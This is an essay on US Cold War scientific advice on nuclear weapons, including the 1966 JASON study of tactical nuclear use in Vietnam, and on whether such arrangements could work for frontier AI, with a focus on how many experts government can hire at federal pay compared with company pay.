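# Cold War scientific advice on weapons and its limits as a model for frontier AI

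## How the US government got scientific advice on nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, the United States government relied on a network of committees, laboratories and research institutes for scientific advice on nuclear weapons. The network grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, and mostly took shape between 1947 and the early 1960s. Its scientists told presidents and defense officials whether a proposed weapon would work, what it would do, and how the Soviet Union might respond. Many of them sat on advisory bodies, which give the government technical judgment but have no power to make decisions.

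Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in this history. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private "frontier companies", such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now train almost all of these models. Officials have to judge how dangerous the models are and what to do about them. Some people propose to help them by reviving parts of the Cold War system, such as a standing group of scientists with security clearances (permission to see classified information, granted after a background check). Whether that would work depends on what the old system needed to work.

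### The advisory bodies

In 1946, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the nuclear weapons program from the Army, and gave it a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians appointed by the president. The Committee first met in January 1947 and elected J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, as chairman. Its members included the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi and the president of Harvard, James Conant. Members kept their ordinary jobs, traveled to Washington several times a year and received a daily fee from the Commission. They could see weapon designs and production figures, and they reported to the five commissioners, who dealt with the president. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the Committee recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. Holbrow (2006), in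 *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war*, writes that Oppenheimer thought the technology uncertain and improved atomic bombs terrible enough already, while Rabi and Fermi thought so large a weapon immoral. Three months later, President Harry Truman ordered the development of the hydrogen bomb.

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) worked more closely with the president and usually gave him its findings in confidence. President Dwight Eisenhower set it up in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, by moving an older and weaker committee into the White House. Its first chairman, James Killian, was the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and became Eisenhower's science adviser. The other members, fewer than twenty, were mostly academic scientists, with a few from industrial laboratories. They served part-time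 at the White House's expense, met for a day or two most months, and could call in other cleared specialists to sit on panels. Because they saw both intelligence on Soviet missiles and the American military services' plans, they could check one service's claims against another's. President Richard Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, after current and former members had publicly opposed projects he favored.

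JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has studied technical questions for US agencies since 1960. Its method came from the summer studies of the 1950s, in which, according to Holbrow, a few dozen scientists spent two or three months together on one large defense problem. A 1952 session on air defense produced the idea of the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radar stations across the Arctic, and Truman approved the first stations that December. JASON made this arrangement permanent. In the mid-1960s it had about forty members. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency set aside one sum for each year's work, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit founded in 1956 to serve the Pentagon, supplied administration and technical help. Seymour Deitchman, who was on the institute's staff, describes JASON's yearly schedule in *An Insider's Account*. Officials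 briefed the members on current problems during the academic year, and the members chose topics with the Defense Department's agreement, then worked on them for about six weeks in the summer. On the last day each team briefed the whole group, and briefings for senior officials followed.

The people who knew the weapons best worked full-time in contractor-operated laboratories, which the government owns and funds but a university or company runs. The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore, where staff designed the nuclear explosives, and an AT&T subsidiary ran Sandia, which engineered the rest of the weapon. These laboratories advised the Atomic Energy Commission and the armed services, and their staff knew the design secrets because they produced them. Analysts who studied how the weapons might be used in a war more often worked at a federally funded research and development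 center (FFRDC), a nonprofit institute that works mainly for the government but is outside the civil service. RAND did this work for the Air Force and the Research Analysis Corporation did it for the Army. The sponsoring agency paid the center under contract, gave it access to classified files and received its reports.

### One study, from a party to the Pentagon

By the spring of 1966, American aircraft had been bombing North Vietnam for a year, but men and supplies were still moving south. That summer, four JASON members decided to examine whether tactical nuclear weapons, those for use on or near a battlefield, would help. They were the physicists Freeman Dyson, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright and the chemist Robert Gomer. Dyson (2003), in *What is JASON?*, traced the decision to an informal party where a high-ranking officer with access to President Lyndon Johnson said it might be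 good to "toss in a nuke from time to time" and keep the other side guessing. Dyson could not tell whether the officer was joking. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded life stories, he attributed the remark to General Maxwell Taylor. If Dyson was right, Taylor seems more likely to have been joking, because the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Vietnam War*, found him more doubtful than other commanders that the United States would need nuclear weapons there.

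The other recollections differ. Weinberg, in *What is JASON?*, remembered a rumor that someone in the Pentagon or the White House was pushing the idea. Deitchman had often heard war planners say that "a few nukes" would close the Mu Gia pass, on the supply route from North Vietnam into Laos. He thought Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, might have raised the question himself, or at least welcomed it. The summer program also covered the results of the bombing and a possible barrier against infiltration. George Kistiakowsky, formerly Eisenhower's second science adviser, took the proposals to McNamara.

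The four men read a wide range of secret material. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) cites the Army's many-volume study of limited nuclear war, Project OREGON TRAIL, along with classified RAND war games, a RAND study of targets, Sandia reports on a bomb that would burrow before exploding, and intelligence tables giving the weights and ranges of Soviet missiles. RAND staff explained the games to them, but they apparently did not see the war plans. Tannenwald shows that the Pacific Command had plans for war with China that included nuclear options, and she finds it curious that the four paid no attention to them. Dyson said decades later that the war games were the only planning for tactical nuclear war he had ever seen.

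They considered the question in narrow military terms, assuming that nuclear weapons would be used only on military targets, only in the theater of ground combat, and with as few civilian casualties as practicable. Weinberg explained that they left out ethical arguments because these would have cast doubt on their impartiality, and because their readers could make ethical judgments as well as they could. He also admitted that the conclusions were much what they had expected, and that he would not have helped write the report if he had expected others. The report's reasoning therefore deserves more attention than its conclusions, since readers could check the reasoning regardless of what Weinberg and his coauthors had hoped to find.

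Dyson and colleagues first considered nuclear strikes on troops. In the Army's war games, a strike on forces fighting a conventional battle caused about 100 enemy casualties on average. The Viet Cong were harder to find because they moved in small groups under trees, and a bigger explosion would not solve that problem. Dyson and colleagues cited an Army exercise in which observers flying at 180 knots made eight sorties over planted targets, including tanks and a missile site, and found none. Observers in a slower aircraft found 31 percent. Against troops in the open, new canisters of small bomblets could achieve the same effect as nuclear weapons more cheaply.

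Blocking the trails looked more promising, since a few hundred large weapons could flatten enough forest to close every pass between North Vietnam and its neighbors. But "a tree can only be blown down once", and the fallen trunks would then shelter anyone working beneath them. The estimate of how long the trails would stay shut relied on a guess that one man could clear ten feet a day, chosen because one foot seemed too little and a hundred too much. At that rate, 50,000 men could reopen a substantial part of the network in a month or two.

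They treated radioactive fallout with more care, as a barrier that men on foot would have to cross. Suppose that Y megatons of fission products lie evenly over a strip L miles long and some miles deep, and that a man walks across at V miles an hour, T days after the explosions. Spreading the same fallout over a deeper strip thins it out but lengthens the walk in proportion, so the depth cancels. Using a standard government handbook on weapon effects, they arrived at a total dose, in rem (a unit of radiation exposure), of roughly

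60,000 × Y / (L × V × T^1.2).

The last term reflects how fast fallout decays. For a barrier two weeks old and a walking speed of three miles an hour, the dose comes to 800 × Y/L. The authors took 40 rem as a dose a man could accept, so the barrier needs at least one megaton for every 20 miles of front every two weeks. A 100-mile front would use 130 megatons a year. Even with 1,000 weapons a year, each would have to yield 130 kilotons, and explosions of that size throw fallout high enough for the wind to carry it a long way. People living 200 miles downwind would receive about 30 rem every two weeks that the wind blew toward them, or about 400 rem a year if it did so half the time. A barrier strong enough to stop someone on foot could therefore kill people living far from it on either side.

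RAND's war games made nuclear weapons look more effective than the Army's did. In one RAND game, 34 weapons killed 33,000 invaders in 26 days. In another, 208 weapons killed 140,000 in 30 days. That is between 650 and 1,000 deaths per weapon, against the Army's average of about 100 casualties. Dyson and colleagues attributed most of the gap to the players. In the Army's games the invaders could adapt to nuclear attack, whereas in RAND's, 310,000 men moved through mountain passes within a few days. They judged RAND's estimates too high by perhaps a factor of ten. All the games were also too short, covering days or weeks of a war that would last years. When Dyson and colleagues imagined the games continuing for two to five years, they kept arriving at a stalemate, with the enemy back in the forest. They conceded that this might show a lack of imagination.

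They then asked what would happen if the Soviet Union supplied nuclear weapons to the other side. American forces sat in 14 large bases containing about 70 target areas, each roughly two miles across. They estimated that one hundred 10-kiloton weapons landing together would essentially end the American capacity to fight in Vietnam, and raised the number to 150 to allow for capture and malfunction. That was a small part of the Soviet stockpile but more than China could supply. Porters could carry nuclear mortars down the Ho Chi Minh Trail in sections over several months, and a diver on a sea sled could tow a bomb into a harbor. Dispersing the bases would cripple them. Shelters would cost about a tenth of what the United States had already invested there, and building them would warn the enemy that nuclear weapons were coming.

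The four men concluded from this imbalance that nuclear weapons would offer no decisive advantage if only the United States used them, and would have strongly adverse effects if the enemy replied in kind. They added that guerrillas elsewhere might copy the example, and that ending the practice of not using nuclear weapons would weaken the barriers to their spread. Despite having promised to keep to technical analysis, they described the political effects as "uniformly bad". They had spent three man-months on the study and called it only a beginning. Tannenwald notes two weaknesses in their argument: officials already thought nuclear strikes on insurgents unlikely, and the Soviet Union guarded its weapons too closely to hand them out readily.

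It is hard to establish whether the study changed the mind of anyone in power. Dyson remembered no official reaction, and Weinberg never learned of any effect. Deitchman attended the Pentagon sessions, though he warned that memory fades over nearly forty years. He recalled McNamara saying that he had already read the summer's results and wanted to ask some questions, then talking mainly about the infiltration barrier. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director until about that time, was sure he had never been briefed on the nuclear study, though Deitchman thought Brown's successor had taken over by then. When Deitchman returned to the Pentagon that fall, he heard no more talk of nuclear weapons in Vietnam and inferred that the study had been effective.

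Two facts weaken the inference. First, McNamara told Tannenwald that he remembered neither the study nor a briefing on it, and that he and his assistant secretary John McNaughton already completely opposed nuclear use, though he allowed that the study might still have been useful. Second, the idea of using nuclear weapons returned in early 1968, when some 6,000 Marines were under siege at Khe Sanh. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked commanders about nuclear options, and Johnson later shut the planning down, according to an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks based on declassified papers. At most, the evidence suggests that the study helped McNamara, who already agreed with it, quiet casual talk of using nuclear weapons for a while.

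The public could not judge the text because it stayed secret until 2002, when the Pentagon released most of it at the request of the Nautilus Institute, a private research group. But JASON's list of titles was not secret, and Dyson told Web of Stories that friends in France and Italy assumed the worst from this title.

### What the advice depended on

Advice like this rested on five conditions. They did not always hold, and the cases where one failed show most clearly what it contributed.

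The government had access to the experts. Jerrold Zacharias, the MIT physicist who led many of the summer studies, recruited from a pool of about 200 scientists, officers and engineers. Holbrow reports that most participants had worked together during the war, at Los Alamos or at MIT's radar laboratory, and that they were easy to recruit because the problems were interesting and they earned extra salary. Their main employers were universities, which let them take the summer away and had no secrets of their own to protect.

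Dyson and Weinberg had no contract, budget or promotion that depended on whether tactical nuclear weapons would be useful in Vietnam. They did have opinions, and Weinberg's were strong enough to decide whether he took part. Such opinions are a smaller problem when the argument is a calculation that another cleared analyst can redo. The military services that paid for advice did have such interests. The Air Force's money and prestige depended on the strategic bomber, and its leaders fought proposals that might diminish the bomber's role.

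The advisers had access to classified information. The Atomic Energy Act made information about nuclear weapons secret, as Restricted Data, from the moment it existed, so nobody without a clearance could have made or even followed the argument about Vietnam. Officials could also withdraw access. The Air Force cut Oppenheimer off from its panels and classified information because he favored alternatives to strategic bombing, and in 1954 the government took away his clearance. Even advisers with a clearance couldn't see everything, as the missing war plans show. Secrecy also kept some findings from people who needed them. Dyson thought the historical part of the OREGON TRAIL report, on why imperial powers lose colonial wars, might have changed the strategy in Vietnam if the Army had made it public.

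McNamara heard the results of the JASON summer study within weeks, while the war still had years to run. The findings remained valid because the facts behind them, such as the weight of a Soviet warhead and the decay of fallout, did not change. In 2003 Dyson still held that any likely adversary would find better nuclear targets among American forces than American forces would find among its own. By contrast, the General Advisory Committee's doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb would work lost their force in 1951, about sixteen months after it gave its advice, when Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a practical design. The Committee's moral objection still stood because it did not depend on the physics.

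Finally, the government owned the weapons, and a president or defense secretary could order a program, stop one, or forbid a use. Deitchman recalled that JASON members gave the sensor barrier, the other product of the 1966 summer, about one chance in twenty of success, and that McNamara liked it enough to go ahead. The same power let officials ignore advice, as Truman did over the hydrogen bomb, or suppress it. In 1951 Project Vista, a summer study at the California Institute of Technology, proposed tactical nuclear weapons for the Army. The Air Force had paid for the study and feared losing uranium and plutonium from its own stockpile. According to Holbrow, it refused to accept the report, and every copy either disappeared after going to the Pentagon or was destroyed. The scientists could not appeal to the public because the work was secret.

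### Who compares nuclear weapons with AI, and who objects

Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Some study the 1930s and 1940s. Katja Grace examined the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret, and Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that secrecy would gain little time for AI safety work. Others adapt the theory of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI infrastructure, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Many discuss an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed such a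 body in 2023. The most recent works draw on the safety regulation of nuclear power plants.

Hatz reports that critics of the comparison mostly say the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is hard to detect, private firms do much of the development, and progress is fast and its direction uncertain. Experts also disagree about how serious AI's risks are, whereas after Hiroshima nobody could doubt what the bomb did. Hatz accepts these differences but still defends the comparison. She finds that authors use it to borrow concepts, learn what will fail, and make bold proposals thinkable, and none of these uses requires the two cases to match closely.

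Her defense holds for those uses. It gives less support for copying an institution, which, unlike those uses, requires circumstances to match in the respects that made the institution work. None of the four subject areas she sorts the literature into is scientific advice to government, although authors on domestic regulation do call for regulators with deep technical expertise. A committee of cleared scientists could be a good model for AI even if chips are nothing like uranium, provided that the experts are available, have no stake in the matter, can see the information they need, can keep up with the field, and can report to someone with the power to act.

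Practitioners raised much the same doubts at a roundtable in Washington on February 10, 2026. The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, held it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. More than 60 people attended from government, industry, universities and think tanks. According to the Federation's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants found the analogy "informative and incomplete". Both technologies could cause catastrophe and attract enormous spending, with under $50 billion spent on the Manhattan Project and over $400 billion invested in AI data centers. But the dangers of nuclear weapons are certain and fairly well understood, while those of AI are uncertain and poorly understood.

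Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote a background essay for the meeting. He noted that inspectors can say how much plutonium is significant, but nobody can set such a clear threshold for computing power, because data, training methods and design also matter. He also doubted that AI would have a moment like Hiroshima that makes its power clear to everyone. Even in the nuclear case, the evidence was open to dispute. American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, but analysts argued over what they meant, and Truman seems to have gone on doubting that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

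Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting said that policymakers often do not know what current models can do, and that AI developers often do not know how nuclear forces operate. Several objected to Washington's habit of invoking the Manhattan Project, because it hides the fact that the US government is "not the sole, or even primary, builder" of frontier AI.

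## Where the experts work and what they are paid

Only the US government built American nuclear weapons, but few of the people who worked on them were civil servants. A university and an AT&T subsidiary ran the weapons laboratories, and firms such as DuPont and Union Carbide ran plants that made the nuclear materials. Judged by who employed the experts, nuclear expertise in 1960 looks almost as private as AI expertise does now.

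The contracts still gave the government control. At Sandia, the government decided what the engineers worked on. AT&T had taken on the laboratory in 1949 at Truman's request and ran it without profit or fee. The company had no nuclear business of its own to protect, and the expertise would stay at the laboratory if the company left. When AT&T gave up the contract in 1993, Martin Marietta took over the laboratory and its staff.

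Weapons work was an extreme case of a common arrangement in which the government paid outside institutions to do research. Federal spending on research and development rose from $100 million a year in the late 1930s to over $10 billion in 1962, and outside institutions did more than 80 percent of the work. The Defense Science Board (1962), a panel of outside scientists that advises the Pentagon, reported that in 1961 the government paid for 60 percent of the nation's basic research and performed 18 percent, while universities performed half. Many physicists who had never held a government job therefore had government grants, and the officials who managed the grants knew whom to contact.

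### An office that could not hire

Contracting was partly a way around government pay scales. The Pentagon learned this from the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, an office that Defense Secretary James Forrestal set up in 1948 to give the Joint Chiefs of Staff impartial judgments of weapons. The group took on the hotly contested question of whether American bombers could carry out the attack on the Soviet Union that the war plans called for. In January 1950, President Truman heard its pessimistic answer at the White House. The bombers depended on overseas bases, aerial refueling was weak, and intelligence on Soviet defenses was thin. Philip Morse, the group's first research director, recalled in his memoirs that Defense Secretary Louis Johnson told Truman the group had found the B-36 a good plane, and Truman snapped that it had found the opposite.

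That one study occupied about two-thirds of the group's available staff. The group had only 15 to 20 permanent civilian analysts and could manage at most two large studies at a time, so its value to the Joint Chiefs depended on hiring more. All four of its research directors complained that they could not hire enough people, and they blamed mainly civil service limits on pay. The third, the Harvard chemist E. Bright Wilson, left in the summer of 1953, and his post stayed empty for a year. Wilson and the general in charge had asked Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and other leading scientists to suggest successors, but nobody they approached would take the job. In February 1954 Eisenhower wrote to the president of the Case Institute of Technology, asking him to release a scientist named Robert Rinehart, but that also failed. Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, finally lent the group William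 Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, for a year.

Analysts had other problems besides pay. Wilson wrote in 1952 that the strain was great, recognition small and promotion unlikely. Because the work was secret, other scientists lost sight of analysts who stayed for several years. In January 1955 the group's new director, Lieutenant General Samuel Anderson, asked for about 100 analysts and set out what it would take to attract them. He wanted a fifth of the group's time left free for projects it chose itself, rapid promotion for good work, decent offices, and some way for scientists to escape their anonymity every two or three years. He also wanted to move the civilians from the government payroll to a contractor's.

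Donald Quarles, the assistant secretary of defense for research, had run Sandia for AT&T and knew how such contracts worked. He first asked MIT to be the contractor, but its president, James Killian, refused because the university already had too much defense work and because he thought no single university should carry the job. Killian then agreed to hold the contract temporarily while he organized several universities to take it over. In April 1956 the California Institute of Technology, Case, MIT, Stanford and Tulane founded the Institute for Defense Analyses, with Killian as chairman and a $500,000 grant from the Ford Foundation as working capital. Nearly all the group's civilian analysts moved to the new payroll but kept doing the same work in the same Pentagon offices, and most outsiders did not notice the change.

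Hiring improved. The group had 17 full-time civilian professionals in mid-1955, and the contractor had 42 a year later, 60 in mid-1957 and about 100 in mid-1959. The universities' names lent the institute prestige, but their officials did little to help it recruit because they were reluctant to steer their best graduate students and young professors out of academic life. The institute's freedom to set salaries and benefits helped more, as did the personal contacts of its existing staff. The new staff were paid from the same defense budget as the old, but under different rules on what the Pentagon could offer them.

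### The Bell Report

When the government pays contractors enough to hire the best people, some of those people come from the government. President John Kennedy's administration began to examine this problem in 1961. Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to review the whole system of research contracts. Bell delivered the report in April 1962. Six other officials also signed it, including McNamara and Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.

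Bell and his colleagues wanted the contracts to continue because they thought a partnership of public and private bodies was the fastest way to make progress. But they insisted that full-time officials had to decide what work to do, who should do it and at what price, and that the government therefore needed its own scientists and engineers who were able "to weigh the views and advice of technical specialists". They found that the government was losing these people, and described "a serious trend toward eroding the competence" of its laboratories, which they attributed partly to competition from its own contractors. In Senate testimony on contracting, the public administration scholar Paul Light quoted their further warning that a series of contracts, "each wholly justified when considered on its own merits", could together wear away the ability to manage research at all (Light 2003, *An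 Update on the Bush Administration's Competitive Sourcing Initiative*).

Bell went further at a congressional hearing that July. According to *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), a post on the defense procurement blog Acquisition Talk, he argued that an agency can only find out which skills it must keep by doing some of the development itself, because no outside source can supply that knowledge. Some government work therefore has to overlap with the contractors' work, even though the overlap looks wasteful in a budget. The Defense Science Board likewise said that government laboratories had to be a "sophisticated buyer".

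In his February 1962 *Special Message to the Congress on Federal Pay Reform*, Kennedy said that staff in grades 14 and 15 of the General Schedule, the main civil service pay scale, earned 20 percent less than people in comparable private jobs. Grade 18, the top, paid $18,500 a year, and a survey of 21 large companies found that private counterparts earned twice as much, or about $37,000. A cabinet secretary earned $25,000, which Kennedy noted was less than the average school superintendent earned in a city of more than half a million people. When he sent the Bell Report to Congress that spring, he singled out its conclusions on pay and urged lawmakers to act in the same session (Kennedy, *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, 1962).

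Congress passed the Federal Salary Reform Act of 1962, which made it policy that federal salaries "should be comparable with private enterprise rates", in the words of the Tax Foundation, a research group that studies taxes and public spending. But President Kennedy had already conceded that full comparability was impossible in the top grades, where the gap was widest and the government's best scientists worked. Custom tied the pay of senior officials to that of Congress, and members were wary of raising their own. One government laboratory director told the Defense Science Board that since a scientist apparently could not earn more than a congressman, the only solution was to hand every government laboratory to a nonprofit contractor.

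The reform did not reverse the movement of work out of government. GAO's *Need for Improved Guidelines in Contracting for Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors* (1969), a study by Congress's auditors, reported that outside organizations accounted for about 80 percent of federal research spending in 1969, the same as in 1962. Acquisition Talk partly blames McNamara, who had signed the Bell Report. His new budgeting system discouraged overlapping projects and favored a single lead contractor for each weapon, which left government engineers with less of the work that Bell thought would keep them competent.

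The contractors who were outbidding the government for experts in 1962 were spending the government's money, and many depended, in words Light quoted from the report, "on sales only to the United States Government". Officials could therefore, in principle, narrow the pay gap by raising federal salaries or by limiting what contractors paid. Bell's group proposed some limits of that kind for contracts awarded without competition. The Defense Science Board objected that rules on salaries tend to tighten over time and would fill the contractors with mediocre people. Frontier companies today earn most of their money from other customers, so Washington controls only the federal side of the gap.

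### Who employs the AI experts now

Private companies now have both the expertise and the equipment for advanced AI. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Egan, Michaels and Withers concluded that a handful of companies have the expertise while the government is "playing catch-up". They reported that the United States houses 74.4 percent of the world's computing power and that private firms own almost 94 percent of that. By those figures, American companies own about 70 percent of the world total, and all other American owners, including the national laboratories and universities, about 4 or 5 percent. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft together planned to spend as much as $320 billion on AI in 2025.

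People learn to train the largest models by training them, so expertise depends on access to computing power. An engineer today can learn to train a frontier model only at a company or one of its few foreign rivals, much as a physicist in 1955 could learn bomb design only at a government laboratory. According to United Nations University, industry produced over 90 percent of the notable models of 2025. The leading companies have also stopped publishing much of what an outsider would need to follow their methods, so reading the literature is a poor substitute for working there.

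The jobs taken by new doctoral graduates are a more hopeful sign. Industry had been hiring most of them, and the 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on the field, put its share of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada at about 70 percent for 2022. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of the newest edition, reports that the number of new AI doctorates in the two countries rose 22 percent between 2022 and 2024, and that the new graduates took jobs in academia, not industry. Companies probably did not stop hiring them altogether, so most likely the additional graduates went to universities. Even so, a larger pool of academics matters to anyone who wants to revive the Cold War committees, because those committees recruited from universities.

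That pool's usefulness depends on what the government needs to know. The JASON study of Vietnam needed no weapon designers, because its writers could take the properties of the bombs from handbooks and laboratory reports. Given comparable information about AI models, academics could design tests of what a model can do and judge whether a company's evidence supports its claims. They would be less help in deciding whether a new training method is likely to produce a sudden jump in ability, because the people who have run experiments on such methods work at the companies.

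Cold War weapons science relied heavily on people born abroad, among them Fermi, Teller and Dyson. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone, although the country still has more of them than any other. Only citizens can hold an ordinary American security clearance, so foreign researchers can work on a frontier model at an American company but could not read a classified report about it.

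Congress already hears more from companies than from universities. It called 102 witnesses on AI in 2025, up from five in 2017, according to BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*. Industry's share rose from 13 to 37 percent, while academia's fell to 15 percent.

### What the gap has become

In 2026 ordinary federal salaries are capped at $197,200, the official rate for an assistant secretary. Like the cap that frustrated the laboratory director in 1962, this one comes from the principle that career staff should not earn more than the officials above them. Consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since then, so the $18,500 that a grade 18 official earned in 1962 would be worth about $200,000 today, which means the ceiling has hardly changed in real terms.

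Company pay has risen a great deal. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across a staff of roughly 4,000. A few very large awards can pull up that average, and it includes people who do no research. It is also a paper value, since employees of a private company can sell shares only when the company allows it, and the price may fall. But it leaves out salaries, and a senior researcher is likely to receive more than the average employee. A researcher who earned $300,000 in salary and $1.5 million in shares would make about nine times the federal ceiling, compared with the ratio of two that Kennedy thought startling in 1962.

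A simple calculation puts this in terms of staff. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026. Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024. Suppose CAISSI has $10 million a year and spends all of it on senior researchers, with nothing for computing, offices or junior staff. Suppose also that benefits and payroll taxes add 35 percent to a federal salary. The calculation leaves them out for the company, which slightly overstates how many researchers the money would hire at company pay. The third row uses a special authority, described below, that lets agencies exceed the usual pay ceiling for a few critical posts.

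| Pay level | Yearly cost of one researcher | Researchers for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Company pay ($300,000 salary, $1.5 million in shares) | $1,800,000 | 5 |
| Ordinary federal ceiling ($197,200) | $266,000 | 37 |
| Critical-post ceiling ($253,100) | $342,000 | 29 |

If half the money went on computing and support staff, the number of researchers would fall to 2 at company pay and 18 at the ordinary ceiling. The number scales with the budget, so a center with $50 million could hire about 27 people at company pay. The assumption about shares matters most. If the share award were half as large, company pay would be $1.05 million and $10 million would pay for nine researchers, still a quarter of the number at federal pay.

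The Pentagon's first contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses for the evaluation group provided $1.7 million for ten months, or about $2 million a year. That is close to $25 million a year in today's money, as prices have risen roughly twelvefold since 1956. The institute had about 50 analysts of its own on average over those months, so the contract provided nearly $500,000 a year for each in today's money, a sum that also covered support staff, borrowed specialists and the institute's fee. That was enough to compete for scientists with any employer in the country in 1956, but today it would cover less than a third of the company pay assumed above.

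### Attempts to close the gap

American agencies have several ways to pay more, most of them modest. Kennedy's 1962 bill included higher rates for occupations in short supply. Agencies still use such rates, but these are also capped at $197,200. For a few posts that need exceptional expertise, an agency can ask permission to pay up to the salary of a cabinet secretary, officially $253,100 in 2026. That is 28 percent above the ordinary ceiling, while the pay gap is about 800 percent.

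Governments can also recruit experts for short terms instead of careers. The US Digital Service, which the White House founded in 2014 after the government's health insurance website failed, brought in engineers for up to four years. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management announced a larger scheme, the US Tech Force, to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000, with technology companies as partners. These schemes mostly recruit people to build and repair government software, and many of the recruits are early in their careers. They ease the government's shortage of engineers but may not supply anyone who has trained a frontier model.

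Serving in a reserve would take even less time. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, proposed a civilian digital reserve whose members would keep their jobs and work for the government at least 38 days a year, close to the time a JASON member gave each summer. The Army tried a military version in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir and the chief product officer of OpenAI. Part-time service removes most of the financial sacrifice, but advisers stay on their company's payroll and keep their shares in it.

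The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and FFRDCs for up to two years, extendable to four, while they keep their home salaries. This is a legal form of the Cold War arrangement, and it would let a computer science professor work at CAISSI without a pay cut. The Act doesn't cover for-profit companies, so the law makes it easiest to borrow from the employers whose share of the experts has shrunk.

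Britain has departed further from its ordinary pay scale than the United States has. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier AI models, adds a technical allowance to the civil service salary. Its 2025 job advertisements offered from £65,000 for junior research posts to £145,000 for the most senior. The top package combined a base salary of £68,770 with an allowance of £76,230, which more than doubled the ordinary salary. At recent exchange rates, £145,000 is a little under $200,000, about the same as the American pay ceiling. The two institutes therefore compare nearly equally with company pay, though the British one had a much larger budget to spend on salaries at that level.

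### Whether people will come for less

Defenders of public hiring reply that lower pay need not prevent an institute from recruiting experts, because some researchers leave companies to work in the public interest and an institute needs dozens of people, not thousands. This argument has considerable merit. The British institute made Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at Google DeepMind, its research director, and hired Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, as its chief technology officer. In 2024 the American institute hired Paul Christiano, who had earlier run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models follow human intentions. The Stanford figures on doctorates also support the argument, since people who choose a university over a frontier company accept much lower pay.

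The older evidence also partly supports the reply. In 1962 Clifford Furnas, who chaired the Defense Science Board's study of government laboratories, listed what he thought a talented young scientist looked for in a job: mental stimulation, freedom from frustration, security and, last, income. He had also asked 30 laboratory directors, officials and industrial research managers what makes a laboratory succeed. Twenty mentioned the working environment, which included pay, sensible personnel rules, good colleagues and freedom to publish. Twelve mentioned facilities, some of them bitterly, after waiting four or five years for equipment they obviously needed. The equivalent for an AI researcher is computing power, and an institute that cannot provide it will lose people who would have accepted the salary.

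Furnas still thought pay mattered. He thought government laboratories failed to attract the best people because of low pay in responsible positions and endless frustration with the bureaucracy, and he wanted both put right. Moreover, his remark about income concerned young scientists, while the gap Kennedy measured was widest at the top. Frontier company shares widen that gap further for people with several years of experience, who are the ones able to judge the companies' work.

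The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group is strong evidence that mission alone is not enough to recruit and keep experts. Its scientists advised the Joint Chiefs on whether the country could win a nuclear war, and they briefed the president in person. A Joint Chiefs committee considered this prestige a real attraction. Yet a top post stayed vacant for a year, and a personal appeal from the president did not fill it. Most scientists who joined stayed only a year or two, on leave from a university or on loan from a company, so the group had to keep replacing them. When salaries and conditions changed but the mission did not, the staff grew about sixfold in four years.

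IDA, the institute that Killian founded, still recruits well. Its undated fact sheet reports 18,000 applications a year for 237 hires, a retention rate of 91 percent and an average tenure of ten years. Some 62 percent of its research staff hold doctorates. These are the institute's own recruiting figures, and they don't show how many applicants are frontier AI researchers. They suggest that secret government work attracts many capable people when the employer can set its own terms and private employers pay somewhat more, as they do for most scientists. Nobody has yet tested whether it would still attract them if private employers paid nine times as much.

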